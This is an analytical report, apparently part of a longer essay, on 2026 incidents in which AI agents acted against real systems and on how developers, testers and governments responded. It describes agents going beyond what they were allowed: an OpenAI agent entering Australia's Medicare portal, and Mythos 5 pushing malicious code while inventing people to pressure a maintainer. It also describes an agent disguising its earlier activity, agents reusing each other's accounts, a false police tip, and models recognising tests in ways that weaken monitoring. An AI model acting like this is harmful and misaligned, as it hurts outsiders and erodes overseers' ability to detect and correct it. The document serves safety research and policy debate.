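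The direct harm was small. OpenAI told the government that the model had read parts of some internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or passwords. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said when he revealed the breach that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

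OpenAI caused most of the delay in disclosing the breach. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and did so by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. The public found out in late September, about fourteen weeks after the breach. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) covers Albanese's complaint about the delay.

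It is less clear than the headlines suggested whether the OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its own code sent visitors to a page that needed no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could not understand the fuss about "an AI agent reading a website". But OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account, which is more than reading. Three days after the doubts appeared, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites. The portal was probably badly set up, and the agent probably also went further than an ordinary visitor would.

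Other evidence makes an innocent explanation less likely. The research lab Transluce found that agents it linked to OpenAI had used real attack techniques on several other sites in May and June, while doing routine data-gathering jobs unrelated to hacking. The most likely cause is over-persistence, in which an agent treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around when it should stop. To confirm this, outsiders would need the agent's activity logs to check whether it recognised the portal's blocks as a refusal. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released those logs when Martin was writing.

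### A British test that reached real people

In late July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's Claude models, took 17 of them. It took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

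In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

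The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on an alert human. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected odd network traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, and AISI published its account on 4 August. That is a far better record than OpenAI's in Australia, though AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

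AISI gave several reasons for the behaviour. The challenge was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. However, some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

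*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports a search for causes inside the model. During the test, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated characters, so it may have attacked them because it mistakenly believed they weren't real. To test this explanation, the AISI researchers recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the notes that the model uses to resume a long task, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

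After about four such edits, when the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, it usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

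Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 gave bad arguments for thinking its target was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. If the model were just confused, it should also have given some bad arguments that the target was real, but the researchers found none that clearly did this. Less capable Claude models made fewer of these errors, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing the task too heavily, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. No one knows exactly when the agent in the original incident understood that it was acting on real people.

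### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam, so it probably wasted very little of anyone's time. Detecting and reporting it took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covered the case.

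These events were milder than the AISI attack, but they are harder to blame on the conditions of a hacking exercise. In September, Anthropic had assessed a separate set of cybersecurity incidents and judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack. Some of the October cases came from Anthropic's own internal use. They suggest that the underlying tendency extends beyond hacking tests, though they don't refute the September judgement, because working around a restriction is less serious than attacking a stranger's software.

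It is still uncertain why the model tends to work around restrictions. It may mistake a restriction for a technical fault and look for another way through, or it may recognise that somebody wants it to stop and carry on regardless. Better instructions might fix the first problem, but the second is a failure of alignment. Either can produce the same action on a website, and the company that investigated this case also made the model.

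### How much they reveal about losing control

None of these agents tried to take power, and investigators found no sign that any of them had an aim beyond finishing its task. Over-persistence would explain most of what they did. Even this explanation, the mildest on offer, is some cause for concern, because the systems Carlsmith worried about would also seek power only as a means to some other goal. Mythos 5 acquired accounts and false identities because they were useful for solving a puzzle, and a more capable system with a larger task would have a use for more power and resources.

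In AISI's test, one agent also disguised its earlier activity, and agents reused each other's accounts. Both kinds of behaviour would matter in a real takeover. When Anthropic assessed separate incidents in September, it found it somewhat reassuring that Claude had never coordinated with other agents or hidden evidence of what it did.

On the other hand, AISI had told the agents to attack something, switched off the filters and left them with internet access. The versions it tested are not on sale. One attentive volunteer stopped the most serious attempt, which fell far short of overpowering a government. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases would look much the same if AI never became dangerous, so they should change a forecast of extinction only slightly.

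AISI later ran a larger study, which is more informative than any single incident. In it, Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
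| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The rate rises with capability among OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and it also rises from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. One reason may be that when Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 held back, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account, and such obstacles stop a model less often as it becomes more capable. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

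This fits the one-process model, in which small and large failures share a cause. It is not evidence about whether some future system will hide its aims and wait, because a safe system and one that was waiting would both score 0% on this test, as Opus 5.5 did.

### What people did about it

Many of the responses plainly address the incidents. Others came later and may have had different causes.

| Response | Date | Status in early December | Connection to the incidents |
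|---|---|---|---|
| Australian cyber agency's notice on AI agents | 24 July | Published | Cites OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's real-time blocking of escape attempts | End of August | Deployed | Answers the summer's incidents |
| Australian taskforce and rapid review | From September | Set up | Answers the Medicare breach |
| End of live internet access in Anthropic's internal evaluations | 9 October | Suspended | Announced with the incidents |
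| Australian AI safety law | 2027 | Planned | Breach strengthened the case for it |
| European Commission investigations | Possibly December | Planned | Follow the companies' disclosures |
| Three US bills | By 4 December | None is law | No clear link |
| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | Until January at least | Amodei denies any |

The earliest response in the table concerned another incident. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, cited this attack in a public notice on 24 July. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government website five weeks earlier. As far as the documents show, OpenAI's security team did not know at that point either.

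Developers changed their own procedures quickest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new filter that blocks an agent's attempt to break out of a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also searched recent transcripts for escapes and found none that had compromised an outside system, though such a search could miss an agent misusing access it already had. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

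OpenAI named four Australian agencies whose sites its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had brought in new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). The Australian government set up its own taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The government's planned AI safety law would be the most lasting result, but Information Age describes the breach as adding to the push for that law, so the breach would be only part of the cause.

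The European Commission could become the first regulator to punish anyone for these incidents. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. OpenAI had also filed an incident report with the Commission after its agents took over a German wiki, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine AI providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators created this power before the incidents, which fits MIRI's condition that somebody must have a workable policy ready. However, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the law's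 research exemption covers this kind of testing, so the Commission may still fail.

It is harder to tell whether the three American bills were responses to the incidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would all create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which fits the software maintainer's case fairly well. This hints at a connection, but members of Congress had many other reasons to act on AI in 2026. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

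All of this depends on somebody disclosing the incident, because almost nobody can take warning from one that a company keeps to itself for two months. Disclosure was patchy. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters uncovered it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026), though OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so.

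### Six weeks, or two to three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go into better security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

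According to Amodei's statement, no single event triggered the delay. The six months in which Claude models were repeatedly found in places they shouldn't have been may still have influenced it, and a company has reasons not to present a delay as the result of its own accidents. But counting the delay as a success for warning shots would mean setting aside the only direct testimony about its cause.

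The six-week training delay may also have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. This is presumably partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Nobody has observed the modelled process before, so the exact number of days deserves little trust. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic's researchers achieve in that time, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If six weeks of alignment work makes the next model noticeably safer, the length of the postponement is a poor measure of the delay's value.

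Still, the comparison with Australia is uncomfortable, because the six-week delay is shorter than the time OpenAI's security team took to record the Medicare breach.

### Cheap warnings or attention without restraint

An optimist can point out that people learned all this with almost no harm done. Nobody died, nobody appears to have lost any medical records, and within months two developers, a testing institute and several governments had changed what they did or started to. The attack on Hugging Face also helped uncover the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found in a review afterwards. The responses show that an incident can prompt a reaction without causing mass death, as the US directive against Fable 5 in June had already suggested.

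A pessimist would point out that nearly all of the reactions limit what agents can reach during a test or help people find out sooner when something goes wrong. NASA's redesign of the shuttle's joint after Challenger was the same kind of repair. None of the responses that clearly came from the incidents slows the development of more capable models, and the one delay that does might slow it by only a few days.

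The optimist and the pessimist are each partly right, but the pessimist's point matters more for extinction. The reassuring inference holds only if people respond to a survivable event by preventing a much worse one. So far they have mostly responded by preventing a repeat of the same event. That could change, because the strongest responses are also the slowest. The investigation of Three Mile Island took seven months, and as of December, fewer than six have passed since the agent entered the Medicare portal.

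Someone who thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely could reasonably say that filters, monitoring and a fine are a proportionate response to a rejected piece of code and a fake police tip, and that the missing restraint is therefore not a failure. The incidents can't settle this, because people who already disagreed about how dangerous AI is also disagree about how much danger the incidents reveal.

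### Why the next signals will be harder to read

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 simulated challenges, but they also recognised more often what the challenges were for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave, in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in the later Claude models and could not say how much of the improvement was due to better alignment and how much to the models being better at guessing that they were being tested.

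A simple calculation illustrates how misleading this could be. Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs where it suspects nothing, as Mythos 5 roughly did, and never attacks when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of runs, it will attack in only 2.4% of runs overall. That is a 25-fold drop, although the model is as dangerous as before whenever it believes the situation is real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

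Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% is lower than 2.4%, so suspicion at that level would not explain all of its improvement. At that level, its attack rate in runs where it was not suspicious would be 7.5%, an eighth of Mythos 5's. But researchers can count only the suspicions a model writes down in its reasoning, and it may have others.

GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely for that reason, as people do in video games. Its 32% could therefore be too high as a guide to real behaviour, while the low figures for the newer Claude models could be too low.

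Motivated reasoning makes the problem worse because it can mislead the monitors too. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor for finished transcripts would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning appeared to justify it.

The fixes made after the incidents may add to the difficulty. The behaviour in July came to light because agents could reach the real internet. Cutting off that access protects strangers, and leaving it open would be hard to defend. But more of the evidence about agents' behaviour will then come from simulations, which the newest models are getting better at detecting. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating an attack in a simulation as serious evidence even if the model's output states that nothing is real. They have no equivalent rule for good behaviour, which is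 now much harder to interpret.
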